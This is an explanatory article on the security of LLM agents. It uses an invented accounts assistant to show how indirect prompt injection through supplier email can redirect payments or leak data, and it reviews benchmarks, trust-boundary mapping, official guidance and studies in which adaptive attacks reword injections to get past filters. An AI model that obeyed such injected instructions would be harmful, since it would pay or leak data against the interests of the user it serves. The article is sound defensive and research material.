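# Limits of the defences around LLM agents: what still gets past them, and why demonstrations overstate safety in production

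## How LLM agents are attacked and what is put around them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop to read data, call tools and act on a user's behalf. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the ordinary code that equips the model with tools. Such agents read mail, browse the web, edit files and move money. According to Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

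An agent acts with its user's permissions, but much of what it reads is written by strangers, who can use that text to try to steer it. Developers respond with defence layers, each of which is a mechanism meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. Layers that work in a test may still fail in a real deployment, partly because of how the agent's loop works.

### One pass through the loop

This example is invented, but every part of it is ordinary. A mid-sized company uses an LLM agent as an accounts assistant. The agent reads the emails and invoices that suppliers send, checks the company's ledger (the record of its suppliers, what it owes them and their bank accounts), pays bills, and sends email from the accounts department's address. An employee asks it to pay the invoice that the paper supplier sent this week, which starts the agent's loop.

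1. The scaffolding puts together one long text, made up of the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's request, and passes it to the model.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. Here it asks for a search of the inbox. The model never touches the inbox itself; the scaffolding runs the search.
3. The scaffolding adds the supplier's email and invoice to the end of the long text and passes the whole thing back to the model.
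4. The model produces the next action on the basis of everything in that text. It might look up the supplier in the ledger, then call the payment tool with an amount and a payee, then send a confirmation. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer in place of another tool call.

The attacker's text enters at step 3. Anyone who knows the accounts department's address can send it text that the model will use to work out its next action, without a password and without using the assistant. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for defences of this sort, therefore treats the user, the model and the scaffolding as trusted, and whatever the tools return as untrusted. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. In *AutoDojo*, the important one is between the agent and the data it reads.

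This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which pointed out that everyone had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper distinguishes passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text on a web page or in a code repository for an application to retrieve, from active delivery, in which the attacker emails it. The accounts assistant is always open to active delivery because its job is to receive mail from outside.

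Ma and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker may have. The first is to make the agent call a tool that the user never asked for, as when the accounts assistant emails a copy of the ledger to an outside address. The second is to make it call the right tool with the attacker's values, so that a genuine bill is paid into the wrong bank account. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same danger as a combination of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The accounts assistant has supplier email as a source and both payments and outgoing mail as sinks, all in the same loop.

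The assistant in the example can't stay safe by ignoring everything suppliers write, because it needs the invoice to determine the amount and the payee. It has to use some of their text and disregard the rest. Ma and colleagues call this type of request "param-open", because the user names the action and leaves its details to outside content. They call a request "action-open" when the user leaves even the action to the content, as in an order to carry out everything on a to-do list. They found attacks considerably more successful on action-open requests.

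### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Developers tag each part of the model's input with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person making the request, and "tool" for whatever a tool returned. System text outranks user text, and tool text should inform the model without commanding it. If the tags worked reliably, the model would not obey an order inside an invoice that a tool returned.

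Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect the internal activity of several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then placed text written like a user's message inside tool tags, the probe still classified it as user text with a probability of up to 88%. Style evidently affects the same internal signal as the tags, and more strongly. This favours attackers, who can choose the style of the text they inject but not the tags the developer puts around it.

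The confusion is also linked to whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where their probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but another of their experiments suggests that the link is causal. Using a different attack, they reworded the injected text to keep its argument but remove the style it was imitating, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Because a probe needs access to a model's internal activity, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on closed models.

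In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can write text that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries fix this flaw. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command.

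A language model has no separate slots for instructions and data. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes that there is only ever the "next token". Trained resistance, detection and marking out the data all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manages to misuse. Engineers can normally fix one, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of misuse. Some risk remains once all the defences are in place, and this is called residual risk. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, David C says, it may be a poor use of an LLM.

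For the accounts assistant, this means asking what the worst thing a hostile supplier could do with direct access to the payment tool would be.

The NCSC's view has not been proved, and David C hedges it ("very possible", "a good chance"), but others share it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), on the company's own browser agent, concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", even though OpenAI has a commercial incentive to conclude the opposite. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that most security researchers think prompt injection cannot be prevented.

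However, this argument concerns models as developers build them now. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters, role labels and written warnings create no hard security boundary, but researchers are working on stronger forms of separation, such as blocks of data that the system treats as non-executable. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that correctly identified the source of a text would resist unfamiliar attacks, whereas one that had memorised known attacks would not. Developers may yet build such a model, but anyone deploying an agent today has to plan without it.

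Even a clean separation would not fully protect the accounts assistant. A forged invoice with the wrong bank details need not contain any instruction, only a false statement in a place where the assistant properly looks for facts. According to OpenAI's 2026 post, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters practise on people, and spotting such an attack becomes as hard as spotting a lie.

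### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a different attack from a prompt injection, although the text of the two can look alike. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the intentions of the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, a third party tries to turn the system against its user. For example, an employee who coaxes the accounts assistant into explaining how to forge a tax certificate is jailbreaking it, while a supplier whose email gets it to pay a bill twice has carried out a prompt injection. The employee is the victim of the supplier's attack, but might also notice the payment and stop it.

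These terms are used inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained on his blog that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". Researchers also speak of "direct" prompt injection when a user's own input overrides the developer's instructions, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections. A buyer who reads that a model resists 99% of attacks should find out which attacks were tested, because a good score against jailbreaks is weak evidence that the model will resist instructions hidden in an invoice.

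### The kinds of defence

The simplest defence is prompt wording, where the developer puts markers around untrusted text or repeats the user's request after it to make the model more likely to stay on task. A filter is a classifier or second model that flags or removes suspicious text before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output. Developers can also train the model itself to resist injections. Anthropic, for example, exposes its Claude models to injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards them for refusing to comply.

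All of these aim to stop the model from following the attacker's text. System-level defences allow for the possibility that the model may still follow it, and use rules enforced outside the model to limit which actions it can take or where data can flow. One such rule would let the accounts assistant pay only into bank accounts that the ledger already holds for that supplier. Human approval requires a person to approve consequential actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI's browser agent, for instance, should ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email.

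Developers normally use several of these defences together. Sources name and group them differently. Ma and colleagues use three families (prompt-level, filter-based and system-level) and divide training methods between prompt-level and system-level. NIST uses model-level controls, system-level controls and human oversight, and counts prompt engineering as system-level, so a product with "system-level protection" in NIST's sense may have only a carefully worded prompt. Below, "system-level" refers only to rules that software enforces outside the model.

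### What the tests measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker's goal is achieved. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, measures it in simulated workplaces where an agent has real tasks to do with working tools. Its banking environment has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill that sits in a file, and 9 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 scenarios. If the attacker's goal is met in 36 of them, the ASR is 25%. Code inspects the simulated bank afterwards to see where the money went. The benchmark doesn't use another language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

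An ASR should always be reported with its unit. An attacker who tries 100 times in each scenario and succeeds once in each has an ASR of 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. Counts of successful attacks can also mislead, because many of the successes may be the same attack repeated (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

An ASR means little unless it is reported with clean utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the defended agent completes when nobody attacks it. An accounts assistant that refuses to open any email has an ASR of zero, but it also fails to pay the bills. Debenedetti and colleagues call clean utility "benign utility". They also report utility under attack, the share of scenarios in which the agent finishes the user's task correctly, with no harmful side effects, while an injection is present.

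Test results also depend on how hard the attacker tried. A static attack uses the same fixed text against every defence. An attacker using an adaptive attack revises it in response to how the defended system behaves. This does not require inside knowledge. The attacker whom Ma and colleagues simulate learns only whether an injection has worked, and a dishonest supplier could learn that from its bank balance. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

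A demo-level result comes from a scripted demonstration, a benchmark or a developer's own test rather than from live use. AgentDojo's percentages are demo-level, and so are the following two results. In one demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox, and the browser agent, asked to write an out-of-office reply, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, and says that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

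Some evidence comes from conditions closer to live use. Salt Labs, a security research group, emailed hidden instructions to a mailbox connected to Manus, a commercial agent. TechRadar reports that Manus ran the researchers' harmless code and warned the owner only afterwards. A patch has since fixed the vulnerability. But the researchers chose the mailbox and wrote the email, so the test doesn't measure how often such emails arrive in ordinary business or how many of them succeed.

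## Mapping and documenting the trust boundaries

Salt Labs needed only one mailbox to reach Manus. Most agents read from many more places, and whoever deploys one has to know what they are before choosing defences or reading test scores. They can find out by drawing a map that lists everything the agent reads and everything it can do, and shows the flows between them. The map should also record in writing what protects each crossing, which is any point where a flow passes over a trust boundary.

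### Drawing the map

The first list should contain every source of text that ends up in the model's input and, beside each one, the people who can write to it. These people often don't own the source. The company owns the accounts mailbox, for example, but anyone with the address can write to it. Outsiders' text can also reach the company's ledger, even though only accounts staff can edit it. Suppose a clerk has been copying suppliers' payment notes from their emails into the ledger's comments field. The assistant then reads strangers' text from a trusted source whenever it looks up the supplier. Whoever compiles the list therefore has to trace text back to the person who first wrote it.

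Some sources of input are easy to forget. Tool descriptions are part of the model's input at every step, and if another company made the ledger connector, that company probably wrote its description too. An attachment can contain text that a human reader can't see. The employee's own request may include a paragraph pasted from a supplier's email.

The second list covers the agent's powers: every tool, the credential (the login or key) behind it, and every route by which information can leave. Credentials need their own entry because a login may permit more than the tool that uses it. The assistant's ledger tool only looks up records, but the login behind it might also permit changes. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance on this from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which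 trains security staff. They recommend that the company's existing access system limit each search to what the user may see and filter the results before they reach the model. An agent working for an employee shouldn't be able to fetch a record that the employee can't open in the ordinary application.

The routes by which data can leave an agent are harder to list than its tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls them almost limitless. Any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen data, even if the request only loads an image. A link can do the same if the agent shows it to a user who then clicks it. The accounts assistant can send email, and it can also fill in the reference line on a payment, which the payee can read. One line can hold a password, though stealing a whole ledger this way would be slow.

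The next step is to draw a diagram of the system. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, suggests treating every data source, agent, model, knowledge base and connected tool as a node. Arrows show each movement of text or requests, and the mapper marks those that cross a trust boundary. Arrows that leave the model need particular care. Once the model has read a supplier's email, that email may prompt the next tool call, so the arrow from the model to the payment tool crosses a boundary even though the company runs both.

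The last step is to write down, for each crossing, what enforces the boundary and what the team merely assumes. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that an attacker has already tricked the model into producing the worst tool call it could at that point. Whatever would still stop the call is enforcement. A standing instruction to pay only known suppliers is an assumption, because it works only through the model, and Rittenhouse and Johnson write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". A filter runs outside the model but catches only some attacks, so the team should record it as "partial" and note what it is known to miss.

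A product can also include a defence that is not switched on in the deployment. A sandbox, for example, limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, but Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes agents whose sandboxes are opt-in. One of them, OpenClaw, runs each session's tool calls in a separate container only if the operator chooses that setting, and its own documentation calls this "not a perfect security boundary". Anyone who copies "sandboxed" from a feature list onto the map is therefore assuming that the sandbox is on and that it works. In 2026 developers found that test environments they had believed closed had reached real systems. Cross (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes*, reports that these systems included the production infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face.

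### Two tests for a dangerous combination

Some combinations of entries are worse than any single entry. One, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could transmit the data. If an agent has all three, someone who writes the untrusted content can get it to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this particular theft, although an agent that can't communicate externally might still be fooled.

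Willison's example of a single tool that supplied all three elements is a connector for GitHub, where many developers keep their code. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools into agents. It let an agent read public issue reports (which an attacker could file), read private code, and publish proposed changes in a way that exposed the private code. Willison has collected dozens of such flaws in commercial products, and says that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route out. But when a user combines one company's mail tool with another's file tool, no vendor can do that, and only the user can see the whole combination.

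The accounts assistant has all three elements of the trifecta: the ledger, the suppliers' email and its own outgoing mail. Removing the outgoing mail and every other route for data to leave would break the trifecta, but a supplier could still get a bill paid into the wrong account, because that attack doesn't need to send any data out. Willison (2025) conceded in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, and that agents with tools are open to other, "even nastier" attacks.

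He was welcoming a broader test that Meta had just published. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking, a file or a bank balance. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty input. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should run only under supervision, with a person approving its actions or another reliable check validating them.

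Meta works through the options for an email assistant, and the same reasoning applies to the accounts assistant. The accounts assistant could drop [A] by reading mail only from trusted senders, but a well-known supplier can still be dishonest, and a fraudster may have taken over an honest supplier's mailbox. It can't drop [B], because it needs the ledger and the payment system to do its job, so the remaining option is to restrict [C]. Meta's email assistant satisfies the rule if it can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Similarly, the accounts assistant could pay only into bank accounts already in the ledger, or only with approval.

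So dropping [C] often means restricting it. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant makes reservations and pays deposits, yet Meta labels it [AB] because a person confirms each action. The safety of such an agent depends on the restriction, so a buyer learns little from a vendor's claim that a product complies with the Rule of Two without knowing what restricts [C] and how well.

The rule has gaps. Willison soon added a correction to his post, which he also quoted on Hacker News (simonw, 2025). Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input [A] and the power to change things [C] as safe, but he disagreed because the two can do harm even without private data. One example is an agent that reads strangers' comments and edits a company's public website. Meta says that an injection in an [AC] configuration will have "no meaningful impact", which is true of its example, a test environment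 where nothing the agent changes matters much, but not in general. Willison remarked that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity, though he had already called the rule the best practical advice available while no defence is reliable.

Counting by session causes another difficulty, because text can remain after a session ends. Suppose the assistant can write comments in the ledger. On Monday it reads a supplier's email and saves a comment based on it. On Tuesday a new session reads the comment and makes a payment. A reviewer who considers the ledger trusted will count only [B] and [C] on Tuesday and approve the session, while one who has traced the comment back to the email will count all three. Meta also lets an agent change configuration within a session, for example by browsing the web first and then accessing internal systems with communication disabled. The attacker's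 text is still in the input after the switch, so the agent must also be unable to change anything inside those systems for this to be safe. Meta's phrase "disabling communication" doesn't strictly require that.

Meta itself says that following the rule is not enough to make an agent safe. The rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, excessive privileges, or what Meta considers lesser outcomes of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Such misinformation matters in an accounts department. If an employee asks whether a supplier has changed banks and the assistant wrongly says yes, the employee may make the payment by hand.

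### Why the map must be written down

A good engineer could do all of this in her head for an agent with four tools. Keeping it in her head becomes a problem when other people rely on it, because every defence depends on conditions elsewhere in the system that may not hold.

A rule that the assistant may pay a supplier only into bank accounts the ledger holds for that supplier is sound as long as nobody hostile can change the ledger. Suppose the developers later give the assistant a tool for updating suppliers' contact details, and the tool can also change bank details. A supplier's email can now get the assistant to change the account and then pay into it, and the payment rule will allow the payment. The finance team's rule and the developers' tool both still work as built, so neither team can see the problem unless somebody has written next to the payment rule that it depends on the assistant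 being unable to edit bank details.

Other defences depend on similar conditions. A filter can check only the text that passes through it, so it depends on nobody adding a source that bypasses it. Ma and colleagues point out that system-level defences need a clean specification of what the agent is supposed to do, although they don't need to recognise an injection.

The same paper is a good example of how to state such conditions. Before testing anything in AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues place the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. They take trust on the agent's side to mean that nobody has tampered with the model, the software that runs the tool calls or the installed defence. The attacker can write to at least one place that the agent will read, try repeatedly, see when an attempt succeeds, and use a strong language model to compose his text. He has no access to the model's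 weights, cannot see inside the agent or its defences, and doesn't know which defence is running or what the user has asked for. In the standard setting, he may also change only the injected passage, not the content around it, so as not to arouse suspicion.

These assumptions fit into half a page, and someone deploying an agent can check each one against their own system. Several don't hold for the accounts assistant. A supplier attacking it through an invoice can probably guess that the user will ask it to pay the invoice. The supplier also writes the whole invoice, while the simulated attacker has to insert a passage into an otherwise genuine page. Both give the supplier an advantage over the simulated attacker. But the supplier may be less able to make repeated attempts, because thirty odd invoices in a week would probably prompt someone to call and ask about them. An AutoDojo score could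 therefore understate or overstate the risk to this deployment, and the written assumptions give the reader a starting point for working out which. If one of the connectors updates itself from another company's server, the assumption that the trusted software hasn't been tampered with also depends on that company's security.

A company can also use the map to judge which tests are relevant to its system. Anthropic's figure for injections in a browser is evidence about attacks through web pages, which the accounts assistant doesn't open. If the map has eight crossings and the vendor tested one, the score applies only to that one.

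### A record for the accounts assistant

The table below is a full record for the invented company. Each row describes one crossing, and the last column lists the events that require someone to review the row again.

| Crossing | Who controls each side | What enforces the boundary | What the team assumes | Owner | What forces a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier email and attachments → model's input | Anyone with the address; the mail team | Partial: a filter that misses some attacks | The filter reads the text inside attachments | Mail team | New file type, new filter version, another mailbox |
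| Employee's request → model's input | Accounts staff; the developers | Company login | Staff do not paste in suppliers' text | Accounts manager | Requests arriving by a new route, such as chat |
| Ledger records → model's input | Accounts staff, and suppliers whose words they copy; finance systems team | Only accounts staff have editing rights | The comments contain nothing a supplier wrote (known to be false) | Finance systems team | Supplier self-service portal, bulk import of records |
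| Model → payment tool | Whoever's text steered the model; finance systems team | The payment service refuses accounts not in the ledger and holds large payments for approval | The ledger's bank details are correct, and the assistant cannot change them | Finance systems team | Any new tool that writes to the ledger, a new limit, a new payment type |
| Model → outgoing email | Whoever's text steered the model; any recipient | Nothing | The model obeys its instruction to write only to suppliers | Nobody yet | At once, then any change to mail permissions |
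| Assistant's answer → employee's screen | Whoever's text steered the model; the employee | The chat window loads no outside images | Staff do not click links in answers | IT support | Any update to the chat window |
| Connector code and tool descriptions → scaffolding | An outside software company; the developers | The developers fix the version and read the changes before updating | The outside company's releases are honest | Developers | Every update, every new tool |
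| Test copy of the assistant → live systems | The testers; finance systems team | The live bank refuses the test credentials | Nobody has left a live password in the test copy | Developers | New test environment, fresh copy of live data |

The row for outgoing email makes the exercise worthwhile because it shows a boundary that nothing enforces and nobody owns, which completes the trifecta. The company could have its mail server deliver the assistant's messages only to addresses in the ledger, a kind of permission rule that a later section examines. Even then, a dishonest supplier would be a permitted recipient and might still obtain a rival's prices. The record should include this remaining risk too.

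The assumption about the ledger's comments is already known to be false. Its entry should stay, marked as false, until the problem is fixed. Until then, the team has to judge every row that depends on the ledger as though a supplier had written part of it. Other assumptions are easy to check. The mail team can find out whether the filter reads attachments by sending one that contains a harmless phrase the filter should flag. The assumption about pasting can't be checked in practice, so it would be wiser to plan as if staff paste suppliers' text all the time.

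The column for owners is there because different people are responsible for different parts. The mail team may replace its filter with a cheaper one without knowing that the accounts assistant depends on it. Each named owner has agreed to announce a change before making it.

### Keeping the record true

Mapping and documenting a trust boundary does not stop an attack, such as a hostile email, from crossing it. The documents also go out of date. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, favours such exercises, but its *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* criticises workshops that take weeks and then "gather dust" while the system changes. An outdated record could do harm if a manager presents it as proof that somebody has dealt with the risk.

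The first half of the objection is correct, and it also applies to tests and audits. A record helps only if someone reads "Nothing" in the enforcement column and acts on it. The usual alternative is to infer safety from a lack of incidents. A passage Willison quotes on his blog describes how people drop their guard because things usually go well and "it worked last time", and how organisations come to confuse the absence of a successful attack with robust security. The accounts assistant might go a year without an incident because its defences are good, or because no supplier has tried an attack. The record helps to tell these apart. Still, the case for mapping rests more on this kind of reasoning than on measurements of how much harm it prevents.

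Maps of trust boundaries go out of date, and the remedies are only partial. Reviews triggered by the events in the table's last column are better than an annual review, because a new tool can undo a payment rule on the day it is added. Thoughtworks recommends letting AI draft the data-flow diagram, the candidate threats and the risk register from the architecture documents, having experts check them, and updating them whenever a feature changes. This saves labour, but architecture documents describe the intended system, so a draft based on them will include a planned sandbox even if nobody switched it on. The experts should compare the draft with the tools and credentials that the running agent loads.

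A team can also keep the record beside the agent's configuration and block any release that changes the list of tools without updating the record. This check would have caught the tool that edits bank details, but it wouldn't catch a clerk's new habit of copying suppliers' notes into the ledger, because no software changed. Someone still has to ask the accounts staff now and then how they actually use the agent.

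How much mapping and documentation is worth doing depends on what the agent can do. Three or four lines are probably enough for an agent that summarises public web pages and has no other tools.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

Official guidance on agents grew quickly during 2026, but much of it is still general. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The list is headed by "agent goal hijack", which includes attacks through hidden prompts. LatticeFlow, which sells AI assessments, breaks the list down into 41 controls. The principle behind the list is "least agency", which according to the security vendor Aikido means giving an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. OWASP's separate list for LLM applications also gives more weight to agency than before. Its 2026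 edition raised "excessive agency" from sixth place to third, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026). The newest addition to the guidance is OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a builder's guide that covers architecture, access controls, the supply chain and testing, for single agents and groups of them.

The cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued similar guidance in May 2026, which Trent (2026) summarises in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, give each agent a distinct identity and few privileges, limit how far damage can spread, and expect agents to behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature.

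NIST has gone furthest on identity. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how an organisation might identify its agents and what metadata about each one is essential, which is close to asking what a record like the one above should contain. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter. The accounts assistant would therefore need its own login, because if it used a clerk's, nobody could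 tell afterwards which of them had made a payment. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is the official text that comes closest to asking for a map of trust boundaries. ("Super intelligence" is the term that federal agencies must now use for AI, under an executive order of September 2026.) Its ten voluntary practices include making inventories of assets and risks, and identifying, mapping and restricting the channels through which agents could communicate without authorisation. The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. But they wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they are concerned with agents that act without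 instructions. A footnote classes actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, which excludes injection as the primary cause of the incidents they have in mind, so a company could adopt all ten practices and still not know who can write to its accounts inbox.

More specific requirements may come from NIST's control overlays, which are sets of security controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue to one kind of system. In its October 2026 update, the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases, and the only downloadable draft was an annotated outline for predictive AI. Buyers therefore can't yet write a finished NIST control set for agents into a contract, but they can ask the vendor for its own boundary record and check whether the assumptions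 column has any entries.

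## Checking defences that try to recognise or ignore injected instructions

The record for the accounts assistant marks the email filter as "partial" and, for outgoing mail, lists only an instruction that the model is supposed to obey. Both defences try to recognise injected instructions or make the model ignore them. Before relying on such a defence, the team has to know what criteria it uses, because an attacker can word instructions to get around them.

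### How the defences work

Prompt-wording defences change the text that the scaffolding puts together at each step. Suppose the inbox search has just returned the supplier's invoice. With spotlighting, the scaffolding transforms the invoice to show where it came from, for example by repeating a special mark throughout it or encoding it in a simple way. The standing instructions tell the model that marked text is information and never a command. With sandwiching, the scaffolding repeats the employee's request after the invoice, so that trusted reminders surround the untrusted text and the genuine task comes last before the model's next action. Nothing checks the action that the model then produces. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that both techniques still depend on the model following instructions,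 and the invoice can interfere with that.

A filter is a separate program that checks the invoice before the agent reads it. The scaffolding passes the invoice to a classifier trained on examples labelled clean or injected. If the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the scaffolding withholds the invoice, removes the suspicious passage or warns the user. Otherwise the agent receives the invoice unchanged. PromptGuard and PIGuard are two such classifiers.

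Two other detectors look for the effects of an injection. DataSentinel has a model repeat a secret word while it processes the document, since an injection that takes over should stop the model from repeating it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and compares the two runs to find actions that came from the document.

A filter can also check what the agent produces. The simplest kind searches each answer for known secrets, such as a password, and blocks the answer if it finds one. More elaborate ones examine every tool call the model proposes. An output filter can stop an attack without recognising the injected instructions, but only if it recognises that the resulting answer or tool call is harmful.

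Some defences train the model itself to resist injected instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main methods. StruQ uses reserved markers to divide the input into an instruction field and a data field, and trains the model to give the instruction field priority. SecAlign pairs each input that contains an injection with two responses, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta-SecAlign extends this to general-purpose models. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model to rank system-level instructions above whatever users and documents supply.

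StruQ comes closest to the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. But a database engine enforces the separation between commands and data, whereas a StruQ model has only learned it from examples, so the protection depends on which examples its developers chose.

### What they respond to

Li and colleagues suspected that models and classifiers learn the wrong features from these examples. Attacks in the training data tend to come late in the input, contain certain words and cover few topics, so a model or classifier can score well in training by reacting to those features without learning anything about malicious intent.

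To test this, they used only harmless inputs and varied one feature at a time. In the first experiment, they put two ordinary exam questions in one prompt. An undefended Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. SecAlign had the same effect, but it was weaker on this model, which refused 3.5% of the first and 34% of the second.

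Another experiment used harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". ProtectAI's filter rejected 54% of them, compared with 14% of ordinary safe prompts, and Lakera's rejected 59%, compared with 9%. The paper's text gives a rise of 40 to 50 points as though it applied to all the defences, but its results show a rise of that size only for these two. The rejection rate rose by 4 points for PromptGuard 2 and by 0 to 16 points for the StruQ and SecAlign models. When Li and colleagues removed the words, ProtectAI's rejection rate fell by 30 points but Lakera's fell by only 11, so something else in those prompts was also triggering Lakera's filter.

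All these errors are false alarms. They matter because a filter that blocks helpful instructions is a nuisance in deployment, but they are only indirect evidence about missed attacks. If a defence reacts to a word or a position, an attacker can presumably avoid that word or position, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

He et al. describe all these defences as extracting features from the untrusted text, or from its effect on a model, and deciding from those features alone. None of them checks whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for. To get past them, an attacker therefore needs to reword the injected instruction so that its goal stays the same but the features change, and a computer can search for such a rewording automatically.

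They compared fixed attack texts with six automated methods that revise the attack based on how the defended agent behaves. The table shows attack success rates for one small open model, Qwen3-4B, averaged over the attacks of each type, with clean utility in the last column.

| Defence | Static attacks (420 cases) | Adaptive attacks (40 cases) | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
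| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |

The two attack columns use different cases, and He and colleagues picked the 40 because the undefended model was vulnerable on them. The fair comparison is therefore between each defence and the undefended model in the same column. PIGuard stopped nine in ten of the static attacks that worked on the undefended model, but none of the adaptive ones. Sandwiching halved the number of successful attacks in both columns. Meta-SecAlign did best against adaptive attacks, but still let through more than a third of those that worked without it.

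The filters' static scores also come with a drop in completed tasks that clean utility doesn't measure. If a filter withholds an invoice, for example, the assistant can't pay it. Under static attack, the agent with PromptGuard finished the user's task in 25.5% of cases, against 44.5% with no defence.

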